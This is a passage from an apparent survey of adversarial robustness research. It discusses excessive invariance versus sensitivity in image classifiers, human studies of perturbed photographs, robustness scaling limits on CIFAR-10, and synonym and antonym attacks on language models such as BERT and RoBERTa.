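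The same fault appeared on the two-spheres task, where the spheres had radii of 1 and 10 in 100 dimensions. The trained network classified all 100,000 new points correctly, yet points could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's classification. Nobody designed this network to ignore part of its input, unlike the classifier that leaves out ten coordinates.

To check that invertibility was not the cause, the researchers also attacked an ordinary ResNet-152. They changed one image's pixels in 3,000 steps, with no limit on the size of the change, until its 1,000 scores approximately matched those of another image. The result again had the content of one image and the scores of the other. The evidence is a set of example pictures, without a success rate.

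The attack on the ResNet, like other attacks without a limit on distance, can also count as a sensitivity attack if the reference image is B, which supplied the content. Adversarial training can therefore remove many of these images just by making it harder to change B's scores with small changes to B.

### Why ordinary training allows it

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the fault to cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. For each training image, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Once p is close to 1, the loss is close to 0, and using further evidence about the label barely reduces it. Cross-entropy therefore encourages a network to use enough information to predict the label, but does little to make it use the rest.

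They express this with mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures how much knowing b reduces uncertainty about a. Because the invertible network loses nothing, its whole code contains as much information about the label y as the image x does. That total can be divided in two ways:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)
I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n)

The vertical bar means "given". For example, I(y; z_n | z_s) is what z_n adds for someone who already knows z_s.

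Suppose every training image of a digit also contains one extra pixel whose position gives away the label. With ten equally common digits, the label carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information, and either the pixel or the digit's shape is enough to determine it. An idealised network could put the pixel in z_s and the shape in z_n:

| Information about the label, in bits | With the extra pixel | After removing it |
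|---|---|---|
| Whole image, I(y; x) | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Class scores, I(y; z_s) | 3.3 | 0 |
| Unused part, I(y; z_n) | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| What the unused part adds, I(y; z_n given z_s) | 0 | 3.3 |

During training, the class scores z_s already contain everything needed to predict the label, so cross-entropy does not train the network to encode the digit's shape in them. Without the pixel, the network's predictions are no better than chance, even though the digit is still readable.

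This explanation applies to ordinary training. Overly robust features add a further cause under norm-bounded training, which favours evidence that survives perturbation.

### Training the unused part to be useless

The proposed remedy, independence cross-entropy, penalises the network for leaving information about the label in z_n. A second classifier tries to predict the label from z_n alone, while the main network tries to make it fail:

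min over θ, max over φ of the average of [ −log p_θ(y | z_s) + log q_φ(y | z_n) ].

Here θ denotes the main network's parameters and φ the second classifier's. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second term rises when the second classifier predicts well, so φ is trained to increase it and θ to reduce it. If the shape of a digit reveals its label, the main network has to move that information from z_n to z_s, the only other place for it. In practice, the objective also included a term to make the numbers in z_n more independent of one another and of z_s.

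Their theorem concerns a change in the data, such as removing the extra pixel. It makes three assumptions:

1. Before the change, z_n contains no information about the label.
2. The change does not make z_n more informative about the label.
3. After the change, knowing z_n does not make z_s more informative about the label.

The third assumption excludes cases where the two parts are useful only together. For example, if the label depends on whether a bit in z_s matches a bit in z_n, neither bit alone helps predict the label.

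In the proof, the first two assumptions imply that I(y; z_n) is still zero after the change, so the second decomposition reduces to I(y; x) = I(y; z_s | z_n). The third assumption implies that this is at most I(y; z_s). But z_s is computed from x, so it cannot contain more information about the label than x does. I(y; x) and I(y; z_s) are therefore equal, which means the class scores contain all the information about the label that the changed images still provide.

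The published theorem is the stronger claim that the scores keep all the information in the *original* images. This cannot be right in general, because if the change replaced every image with unrelated static, all three assumptions could hold, but the scores would contain no information about the label. Even the weaker result does not guarantee correct answers. The scores could contain all the information and still be highest for the wrong class, for instance if the change swapped the scores for 3 and 5.

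The first assumption did not hold in the experiments either. After ordinary training on MNIST, a classifier that used only z_n had a test error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the main classifier's 0.39%. After training with the new loss, its reported error was 27.7%, which would mean it still classified 72% of the digits correctly. That figure may be an accuracy instead, since the training figure is higher, at 40.2%. Either way, the classifier did better than guessing, which would be right about 10% of the time, so z_n still contained information about the label. The main classifier's error barely changed, at 0.38%, and swapping in another digit's z_n now mostly changed the digit's style, not its identity.

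To test the loss on changed data, the researchers created two versions of a dataset called shiftMNIST. One adds the label-revealing pixel to the training images but not to the test images. The other gives each digit class its own type of background texture in training but pairs textures and digits at random in testing. The table gives the error rates on the changed test images.

| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
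|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, independence cross-entropy | 34.7% | 60.0% |

While the clues were still reliable, no network had an error above about 0.5%. The paper's headline improvements of up to 38 and 28 percentage points compare the new loss on the invertible network with cross-entropy on a ResNet. When both losses were used on the invertible network, the new one reduced the error by 22 and 14 points. Even then, the network misread a third of ordinary digits because one pixel was missing, so it still ignored much of their shape.

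### Robust networks seem to ignore less

These experiments used undefended networks. When researchers repeated the search for matching codes in adversarially trained networks, they got results that seem to contradict those on handwritten digits.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared ordinary ResNet-50s with ones adversarially trained under ℓ2 at radius 3. They took the code from the last hidden layer, R(x), and changed a source image x₁ to match the code of a target image x₂:

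minimise over δ: ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂.

With an ordinary network, the result usually still looked like the source, but with a robust network it came to resemble the target, whether the search started from another photograph or from random noise. This worked even for targets from classes not in the training data.

They then limited how far the search could move from the source. A small change brought the ordinary network's code close to the target's, but the robust network's code came close only when the limit was far above the training radius of 3. On ImageNet, adversarial training had raised accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 35.2% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 76.1% to 57.9%.

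Engstrom and colleagues judged resemblance by eye themselves, but in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) asked other people. They changed random noise until its code matched that of a target photograph, then asked whether the result looked more like the photograph or the original noise. Three people judged 100 images for each network. The table shows how often they chose the photograph.

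| Network | Training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 96.0% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 38.8% |
| InceptionV3 | CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 82.0% |
| DenseNet121 | CIFAR-10 | 9.8% | 98.7% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.0% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 5.3% | 99.5% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 0.0% | 95.5% |

The two kinds of training give very different results, but robustness does not explain all of the difference. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained VGG16 and ResNet-18 were 48% and 51% accurate under attack, yet people chose the photograph far less often for VGG16. The test is also easy to pass, because an image that only faintly resembles a photograph still looks more like it than like static.

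How researchers search for matching images also affects the result. Some earlier studies had found human-like codes even in ordinary networks, because their searches favoured smooth, natural-looking pictures. Nanda and colleagues instead favoured images that looked unlike the target while still matching its code. They measured resemblance with LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to people. With this search, the share of matching images that resembled the target fell from 63% to 0.3% for the robust CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and from 51% to 14% for the robust ImageNet ResNet-50.

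LPIPS both guided this search and scored its results, so the scores may exaggerate the drop. But the published examples look nothing like their targets. Robust networks therefore still give similar representations to some very different images, though a search rarely ends at such an image unless it is designed to find one.

### A harder test with human observers

Vision scientists call two physically different stimuli metamers if an observer cannot tell them apart. For example, two mixtures of light can contain different wavelengths but look the same colour. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to networks. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer as a natural image or sound.

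They made metamers of 400 photographs, starting from noise, and kept only those that the network still classified like the original. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "clock". They recognised about nine in ten natural photographs, but their accuracy fell close to chance (about 6%) on metamers from the last layers of ten networks without adversarial training. People also could not make out the words in late-layer metamers from networks trained on speech, even though the networks still recognised them.

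Adversarial training made the metamers of all five vision networks tested easier for people to recognise, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. But people still recognised late-layer metamers less often than natural photographs. Naming an object is a stricter test than the one Nanda and colleagues used, because it takes more than seeing that a picture is not pure noise.

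More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and metamer recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, mostly because adversarially trained networks did better than the rest on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an older image network, were about equally robust, but people recognised one version's metamers much more often than the other's.

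Other networks also failed to recognise most late-layer metamers from ordinary networks, but recognised more of those from adversarially trained ones. Feather and colleagues infer that each ordinary network has invariances that neither people nor other networks share, and that adversarial training removes some of them.

Many of the unrecognisable metamers look like noise. They show that a network ignores things people notice, but they have no correct label, so they are not invariance adversarial examples. The swapped images of Jacobsen and colleagues do show another class, and would count as such examples if there were no limit on distance.

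### Why both findings can be true

Adversarial training made hidden codes more human-like in these studies, but it also made networks more likely to keep the same answer when a small change turned one handwritten digit into another. These findings are compatible because the metamer studies match internal codes and let the image change by any amount, while the digit experiments compare final answers within a norm ball.

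A network's final label contains much less information than its code. Suppose the code is a single number, and the network labels an image "3" if the number is below 1 and "5" otherwise. A handwritten 3 has the code 0.2, and redrawing it as a 5 raises the code to 0.8. The two images have different codes, so they are not metamers, but the network labels both "3". A network could make this error even if images with matching codes always looked alike.

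A classifier can also be robust and still fail the test that Feather and colleagues use. They describe robustness as requiring that every image people cannot distinguish from the original get the original's label. Their test requires that people recognise every image whose code matches the original's. For any image of a 3, a classifier that always answers "3" meets the first requirement but not the second.

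The size of the training radius probably also matters. When Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, the ℓ2 change was 19, more than six times the radius of 3 that Engstrom and colleagues used. Most changes within that radius are likely to be nuisance changes, and learning to ignore them should bring a network closer to human vision. On MNIST, many semantic changes fall within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, so robust training at that radius teaches the network to ignore those too.

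### Comparing what robust networks respond to

More recent studies have compared the small changes that different networks respond to most. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted networks to brain scans of four people who viewed the same 1,000 images. Each fitted model predicts activity in brain regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places. Standard networks predicted the scans about equally well, but a small perturbation that strongly changed one model's prediction had little effect on the others.

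Perturbations designed for robust networks transferred better, especially to other robust networks. Large ones also changed the images in ways that made sense. For example, raising the predicted response of the face region made an image more face-like. McNeal and Ratan Murty conclude that robust networks are better models of what the brain responds to, but they did not show the altered images to anyone in a scanner. Unlike the standard networks, the robust ones also all had the same architecture, which may explain part of their similarity.

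Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, avoided that problem by using ResNet-18 throughout. They trained some networks on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and others with one of three robust methods, which were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and two variants, TRADES and MART. They then looked for smooth distortions of an image to which one group of networks responded more strongly than another. On their measure of separation, ordinary networks differed from the Mądry, TRADES and MART networks by 0.99, 1.22 and 1.14. The Mądry networks differed from the TRADES networks by only 0.28 and hardly at all from the MART networks. Different robust methods therefore lead to similar sensitivities, even when the architecture is the same. The paper also compares recordings from different areas of the mouse visual cortex with one another, but not with these networks,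 so it does not show whether the shared sensitivities resemble a brain's.

In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) measured human metamers directly. They altered photographs step by step along directions taken from the features of a robust ResNet-50, and used each participant's answers to find the point at which the change became noticeable. People were worse at noticing changes to the network's early-layer features than to its late-layer ones. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches human vision less well in its early layers, whereas Feather and colleagues found the largest mismatch in the late ones. But the two experiments test opposite errors. Kamao and colleagues looked for changes that affect the network's features but that people miss, while Feather and colleagues looked for changes that people notice but that barely affect the network's features. The two results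 are compatible, since a network can be too sensitive in its early layers and too invariant in its late ones.

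## When small perturbations change what people see in photographs

Perturbations designed for robust networks often change a photograph in ways that make sense to people. If a change within the usual radius can make people see a different object, norm-bounded defences have the same problem on photographs as on handwritten digits. Whether people see a different object depends on the radius and on the network the attacker uses to design the change.

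### Why attacks on robust networks draw another class

Tsipras and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ perturbations of radius up to 4/255, then attacked it with a radius of 0.125 (about 32/255). The altered photographs often looked like members of another class. When they attacked an ordinary network at the same radius, the altered photographs looked like noisy copies of the originals.

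An attack follows the gradient, so it changes whatever the network responds to most. *Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense using Diffusion Models* (2022) explains geometrically why a very small change can fool an ordinary classifier. Natural images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. The classifier's decision boundary runs nearly parallel to this surface, so a very small step off the surface, with no visual meaning, is enough to cross it.

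Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, made this idea measurable. Let g be the gradient of one class's score with respect to the pixels, and let g_off be the part of it at right angles to the surface. Small random noise, equally strong in every direction, changes the score by an average squared amount proportional to ‖g‖². The off-surface part of the noise contributes an amount proportional to ‖g_off‖². The off-surface share of the network's sensitivity is therefore

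‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖².

The same ratio measures how much of the gradient points off the surface, so a network that hardly responds to off-surface noise must have a gradient that lies almost entirely along the surface.

Suppose a score changes by 1 per unit of movement along the surface and by 10 per unit off it. The off-surface share is 100/101, or 99%, and an attacker can lower the score by 0.5 with a step of 0.05. If robust training reduces the 10 to 0.5, the share falls to 0.25/1.25, or 20%. Lowering the score by 0.5 then takes a step of 0.45, mostly along the surface, towards other natural images.

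Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but Srinivas and colleagues argue that it removes off-surface sensitivity first. Their reasoning is that the training images lie on the surface, so the network needs some sensitivity along it to tell the classes apart. They observed this effect in CIFAR-10 networks trained with three robust methods, but did not prove it for deep networks.

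Kaur, Cohen and Lipton showed in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) that the effect occurs with randomized smoothing as well as adversarial training. Randomized smoothing averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an image. Ganz, Kawar and Elad found in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (2022) that, conversely, training a network to have meaningful gradients made it more robust.

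### Radii of 16/255 and 32/255

Tsipras and colleagues pointed out that perturbations as large as those in their pictures can change an image's true class, so training against them would be impossible. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem while designing a training method for larger perturbations in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. They treat changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible. At 16/255 some attacked images look partly like another class, and at 32/255 an attack often changes the label that a person would give.

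In one example, an attack at 16/255 makes a frog look partly like a deer, but adversarial training still uses the label "frog". Random-search attacks of the same size, which don't use the gradient, tend to leave the object recognisable. Perturbations up to this size therefore include some that a classifier should ignore and others that it should respond to.

Addepalli and colleagues attribute a loss of accuracy on unperturbed images to this conflict. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several existing methods, including TRADES and AWP, which perturbs the network's parameters as well as the images during training.

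| Training method | Ordinary accuracy, trained at 8/255 | Ordinary accuracy, trained at 16/255 | Accuracy under attack at 16/255, trained at 8/255 | Accuracy under attack at 16/255, trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 81.1% | 64.9% | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| AWP | 80.5% | 71.6% | 19.7% | 15.9% |
| TRADES | 80.5% | 75.3% | 19.3% | 10.1% |

Conflicting labels may explain part of the loss, but probably not all of it. With AWP and TRADES, training at the larger radius made the networks less robust at that radius, which suggests the training itself also worked badly.

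### Changing the category that people report

Example pictures can show that an attack sometimes changes what people see, but not how often. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured this with 119 people recruited online. Each person saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of nine categories, such as "dog", "frog" or "crab".

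The researchers used ResNet-50 networks to design perturbations to photographs with an ℓ2 norm of up to 30. For comparison, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and people can still recognise objects under random noise of norm 30.

Attacks of size 30 on a network trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3 changed about 90% of people's answers. When attacks were designed to produce a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Attacks on an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category, within the same size limit, did not work either. The results were similar for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the short exposure does not explain them.

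Changes of the same ℓ2 size can therefore affect people very differently. This was also true in the goldfinch and pineapple example, but here an automated attack found the changes and a large group of people judged the results.

However, a size of 30 is much larger than standard benchmarks allow. The usual ImageNet radius is 4/255 under ℓ∞. Even if all 150,528 colour values change by that much, the ℓ2 size is only √150,528 × 4/255 ≈ 6.1, about a fifth of 30. The experiment shows that a large ball contains many semantic changes, but it doesn't show whether the smaller balls used in benchmarks contain any.

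Gaziv and colleagues also tested the images on a second network, which was trained in the same way but not used to design them. People needed changes about twice as large as this network did before their answers changed as often. The network was still too sensitive compared with people, so the experiment gives no sign that the robust networks ignored too much.

### A ceiling near 90% on CIFAR-10

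Bartoldson and colleagues studied a commonly used radius, 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They asked why robust accuracy on such a simple dataset remained far below 100%, and whether larger networks and more data would close the gap.

They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes modified versions of projected gradient descent and an attack that searches without gradients. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by this score, so results from different papers can be compared.

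To predict the effect of scale, the researchers trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. The images came from generators of varying quality. The researchers then fitted a formula to the networks' losses under attack. For artificial images of perfect quality, the formula is

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A second fit converts the loss into accuracy:

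accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

For 316 million parameters and 100 million images, the loss is 0.061 + 0.143 + 0.48 = 0.684, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 74%. As N and D grow without limit, the first two terms shrink to zero but the 0.48 remains, so the accuracy approaches 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48 ≈ 90%.

The exact ceiling is uncertain because none of the networks came close to it. Another formula that fitted the results has a remaining loss of 0.52, which corresponds to 87% under the same conversion. Both formulas describe one family of networks and one style of training, so a better method might have a different ceiling.

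Even with unlimited data, reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024 about 3,000 years. They trained their best network, which had 366 million parameters, on 500 million artificial images, some of them repeated. It correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered test images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, the latter about three percentage points more than the previous best.

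### What people saw in the attacked images

A ceiling below 100% could come from a flaw in the formulas or from some attacked images no longer showing the object named by their label. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues reviewed all 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under attack.

Three people labelled each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. They later labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can process images, served as a fourth rater for the attacked versions. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

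The 727 invalid images make up 7.3% of the whole test set, so small changes altered what people saw despite the wide separation that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 classes.

On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. If they also labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, as the network did, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

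| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person, estimated | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The network's higher score is 7,371 correct answers out of the 9,273 remaining images. Excluding the invalid images was bound to raise the score, because the network had got all of them wrong.

The human estimate of 90.46% is very close to the predicted ceiling of 90%, but it measures how well people do on images designed to fool one existing network, while the ceiling is for an ideally large network facing attacks designed for that network. Attacks on a more robust network might more often change what people see. In experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, attacks on a robust network did so more often than attacks on an ordinary one.

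The attack does not account for all of the human errors either. People's accuracy was about 25 points lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions, which puts it at about 89% on the latter. They therefore misread roughly one in nine images even without the attack. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and the ones the network got wrong may have been harder than average before they were altered.

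There were also only three raters, all from the research team, and they knew the dataset and knew that the images had been altered. A larger group of outsiders might disagree with them about which images are valid. Bartoldson and colleagues published some of the images as an online quiz so that others could check.

About 72% of the images that the network got wrong were still valid. Even if the exact share is different, most of its failures were real, so excessive sensitivity remains the larger problem on CIFAR-10 at this radius.

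### When the benchmark marks a sensible answer wrong

Bartoldson and colleagues divide the invalid images into two groups. "Ambiguous" images show no clear object. "Deceptive" images, which make up 39% of the invalid ones, lead the network and most of the people to the same new answer. In one published example, a perturbed picture of a horse looks like a dog.

AutoAttack counts the network's answer "dog" as an error because the original label was "horse", even though people now see a dog too.

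About 284 images, or 2.8% of the test set, are deceptive. Counting the network's new answers on these as correct and leaving out the ambiguous images would give the network a score of about 80.1%, slightly higher than its score with all the invalid images excluded.

The usual benchmark rewards excessive invariance on these images, since a network that kept answering "horse" would score higher even though it would be making an invariance error. But this does not show that current networks are excessively invariant, because on the deceptive images the network changed its answer when people did.

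The study could not have found invariance errors, because it examined only images that the network labelled wrongly. Any invariance errors would be among the 7,371 images that the network still labelled as before, and the raters did not check whether any of those had come to look like something else. AutoAttack is also poorly suited to finding changes that alter only people's answers, because it searches for changes that alter the network's answer.

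On MNIST, a network's certified accuracy was far above what a perfect classifier would score, so the scores alone showed that the network ignored semantic changes. The best CIFAR-10 scores are still well below the estimated ceiling of 90%, so they do not imply the same about those networks.

### Do photograph models ignore too much?

A direct test would apply small changes that alter what people see, chosen without regard to how the tested network responds, and count how often the network's prediction stays the same. The experiment by Yeats and colleagues comes closest to this test. They found that robustly trained models did very poorly on images altered by a generator. This is evidence of excessive invariance in image models, provided that the generator changed each image's class as intended.

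Srinivas and colleagues provide less direct evidence. They estimated the surface of natural images with a second network, then measured how strongly CIFAR-10 classifiers responded to random changes along it. As they strengthened robust training, this response at first stayed about the same. Under very strong training it fell, and ordinary accuracy fell steeply with it. They call this regime "excessive robustness". Accuracy also declined when they trained networks this strongly on a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

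We would expect a network that ignores semantic changes to respond more weakly along the surface. But random movement along the surface does not necessarily turn one object into another, so the measurement does not count invariance errors. The loss of ordinary accuracy also makes this regime easy to notice. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues shows no such collapse, with an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%.

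Training could still teach the network a milder form of the fault. When Bartoldson and colleagues altered the same horse image with the weaker attack used in training, the result looked like something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training would present this image to the network with the label "horse". The researchers show only one such image, so it is unclear how often this happens or how much it affects the trained network.

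The January 2025 report *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* adds a little evidence that changes within 8/255 can alter what people see. It concerns a defence that combines predictions from many layers of a network, each of which processes an image at several resolutions. An earlier attack had apparently reduced the defence's accuracy to almost zero. But its code started each round from the already altered image, so after 20 rounds a pixel could have changed by 160/255 instead of 8/255.

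With the limit enforced, the defence kept a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The note reports that successful attacks affected people in similar ways "not infrequently", but its only test with an audience used the house and sea example described earlier. As with the deceptive images, the model and the audience changed their answers in the same way, so the examples do not show excessive invariance either.

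### Scores and benchmarks in 2026

Progress on the standard benchmark has been slow since 2024. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the leading RobustBench models as of July 2026:

| Dataset | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

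The leading CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' network and scores less than two points higher. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports a higher score. Wang replaced the final layer of Bartoldson and colleagues' network with one that compares an image's features with typical features of each class. This raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. The same method raised an ImageNet network's robust accuracy from 58.3% to 60.6% on a sample of 5,000 images. Wang used different attacks because standard gradient attacks are unreliable against this design, so the scores are not directly comparable with those on RobustBench.

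RobustBench does not appear to have adopted the proposal to exclude invalid images. According to Bunzel, its newest model is from 2024 and its datasets have not changed for years. A fixed list of exclusions would also be hard to maintain, because an attack designed for another network could make different images invalid.

Other researchers avoid the problem by choosing changes that people can see but that leave the object recognisable. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 36 image models with such changes, of unlimited size, including semi-transparent geometric patterns laid over ImageNet photographs. For one of the most effective patterns, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues asked six people to identify objects from ten classes, and average accuracy stayed above 93% even at the pattern's highest opacity. This supports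 keeping the photographs' original labels when that pattern is applied, but a test in which the correct label never changes can detect only excessive sensitivity.

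## The same trade-off in language models and reward models

Researchers usually have to ask people whether a small change to a photograph alters the correct answer. In text, a program can often change the correct answer by replacing a word with its opposite. Chen and colleagues used such replacements in 2022 for the first direct test of whether robust training makes language models ignore changes that alter the correct answer.

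### What replaces the norm ball

A word can't be changed by 3% the way a pixel's brightness can, so researchers define small changes to text differently. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu et al., 2023) describes attacks that misspell words, substitute them or paraphrase whole sentences. These attacks typically rely on the assumption that the edit preserves the meaning and therefore the correct label. Norm-bounded defences also rely on the assumption that the correct label stays the same at every point in the ball.

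One replacement for the ball is a list of allowed swaps for each word. The attacker may use any sentence these swaps can produce. If each word in a ten-word sentence has four listed synonyms, the attacker can choose from 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, sentences, including the original.

Another substitute is closeness of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or sentences. Two embeddings are close when they point in nearly the same direction, and the attacker may use only replacements whose closeness to the original is above some threshold. However, words that occur in similar contexts, such as "hot" and "cold", tend to have close embeddings, so close embeddings do not guarantee the same meaning.

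Chen and colleagues give an example from a task in which a model decides whether two questions are duplicates. The second question is always "What's the main difference between digital and analog?"

| First question | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What's the difference between analog and digital system? | duplicate | duplicate |
| What's the difference between analog and digitized system? | duplicate | not duplicate |
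| What's the sameness between analog and digital system? | not duplicate | duplicate |

The correct answer stays the same after the synonym swap and changes after the antonym swap, but the model gets both wrong. Each swap changes one word, so a limit on the number of changed words can't distinguish them. In the experiments, the synonym attacker could replace every word, but the antonym attacker could replace only one. A sentence with the same label as the original could therefore be further from it than one with a different label, which is another example of distance-oracle misalignment.

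### Robust training against synonyms

The main experiment used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which a model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the language models BERT and RoBERTa in several ways, including SAFER, a certified method that randomly replaces words with listed synonyms throughout training, and A2T, a more conventional form of adversarial training. They then attacked each model by replacing words with synonyms or antonyms. Synonym attacks succeeded if the prediction changed, and antonym attacks succeeded if it stayed the same.

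| RoBERTa on MNLI | Ordinary accuracy | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| A2T | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Balanced training, triplet version | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER cut the success rate of synonym attacks by two thirds but made antonym attacks more successful. It had the same two effects with BERT and on the duplicate-question task, where the success rate of synonym attacks against RoBERTa fell from 18.9% to 4.9% and that of antonym attacks rose from 40.5% to 46.1%.

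The trade-off did not appear in every test. A2T made RoBERTa more robust to synonym substitutions on MNLI with hardly any effect on antonym attacks. On the duplicate-question task, it reduced both kinds of error in BERT. When the attack added or removed a "not" instead of using an antonym, SAFER showed a trade-off for duplicate questions but no significant one on MNLI.

This variation makes sense because a model can be robust to true synonyms and still respond to antonyms. Unlike a norm ball that reaches into another class, a list of true synonyms need not contain any change that alters the label. The SAFER models therefore seem to have learned to ignore a wider range of word changes than their training required, much as digit classifiers trained at small radii became less responsive to larger changes. A faulty list would be more like such a norm ball. Chen and colleagues chose synonyms by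 the similarity of their word embeddings, so training would have treated any opposites that passed the threshold as synonyms.

Antonym swaps are imperfect too, because they do not always change the label. "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" implies "we should have some outdoor activities", and it still does if "great" becomes "bad". Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by attacking only pairs where an antonym was likely to change the label. Some attacks counted as successes may still have produced correct answers, so the 56% for ordinary training probably overstates the error rate. This overcounting alone would not explain why the rate rose after SAFER training.

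### Training on both kinds of change

Balanced adversarial training, the remedy that Chen and colleagues propose, uses synonym and antonym swaps together. For each sentence x, a program creates a version x_s with synonyms and a version x_a with an antonym. The triplet version of the method adds this term to the ordinary loss:

λ · max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a)).

Here d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two sentences, m is a margin and λ sets the weight of the term. The loss falls when the synonym version moves closer to the original or the antonym version moves away. Distances lie between 0 and 1, and a margin of 1 worked best. With that margin, a distance of 0.1 to the synonym version and 0.3 to the antonym version gives a loss of 0.8. Increasing the antonym distance to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.2.

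A second, pairwise version of the method penalises the two distances separately. It also helped, but the triplet version usually did better against antonyms.

For RoBERTa on MNLI, triplet training reduced antonym attack success from 56% to 33%, but synonym attack success only from 31% to 28%. SAFER had reduced synonym attack success to 10%, so triplet training lost most of that protection. The antonyms in training and testing came from the same dictionary, so some of the improvement may not extend to other changes of meaning. When an antonym leaves the label unchanged, triplet training encourages the wrong behaviour, because it pushes apart two sentences that should get the same label.

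### Questions that no longer make sense

Reading-comprehension programs had already shown the same two faults. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) pointed out that existing remedies reduced one without addressing the other.

Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) focused on excessive invariance in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*. They gave a BERT model a passage about a fort that the Spanish had renamed San Mateo. Asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?", the model answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When they replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer", the probability of that answer rose to 99%, although the passage contained no answer to the new question.

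Their attack replaced names in a question with other names of the same type, and succeeded if the model gave its original answer with a higher probability than before. With the largest search they report for this model, the attack succeeded on 54.7% of the questions tested, even though the training data included unanswerable questions. Of 100 successful attacks they inspected, 84 were well-formed questions that needed a different answer or had none. Swapping other kinds of words succeeded on up to 95% of questions, but only about half of those attacks were valid.

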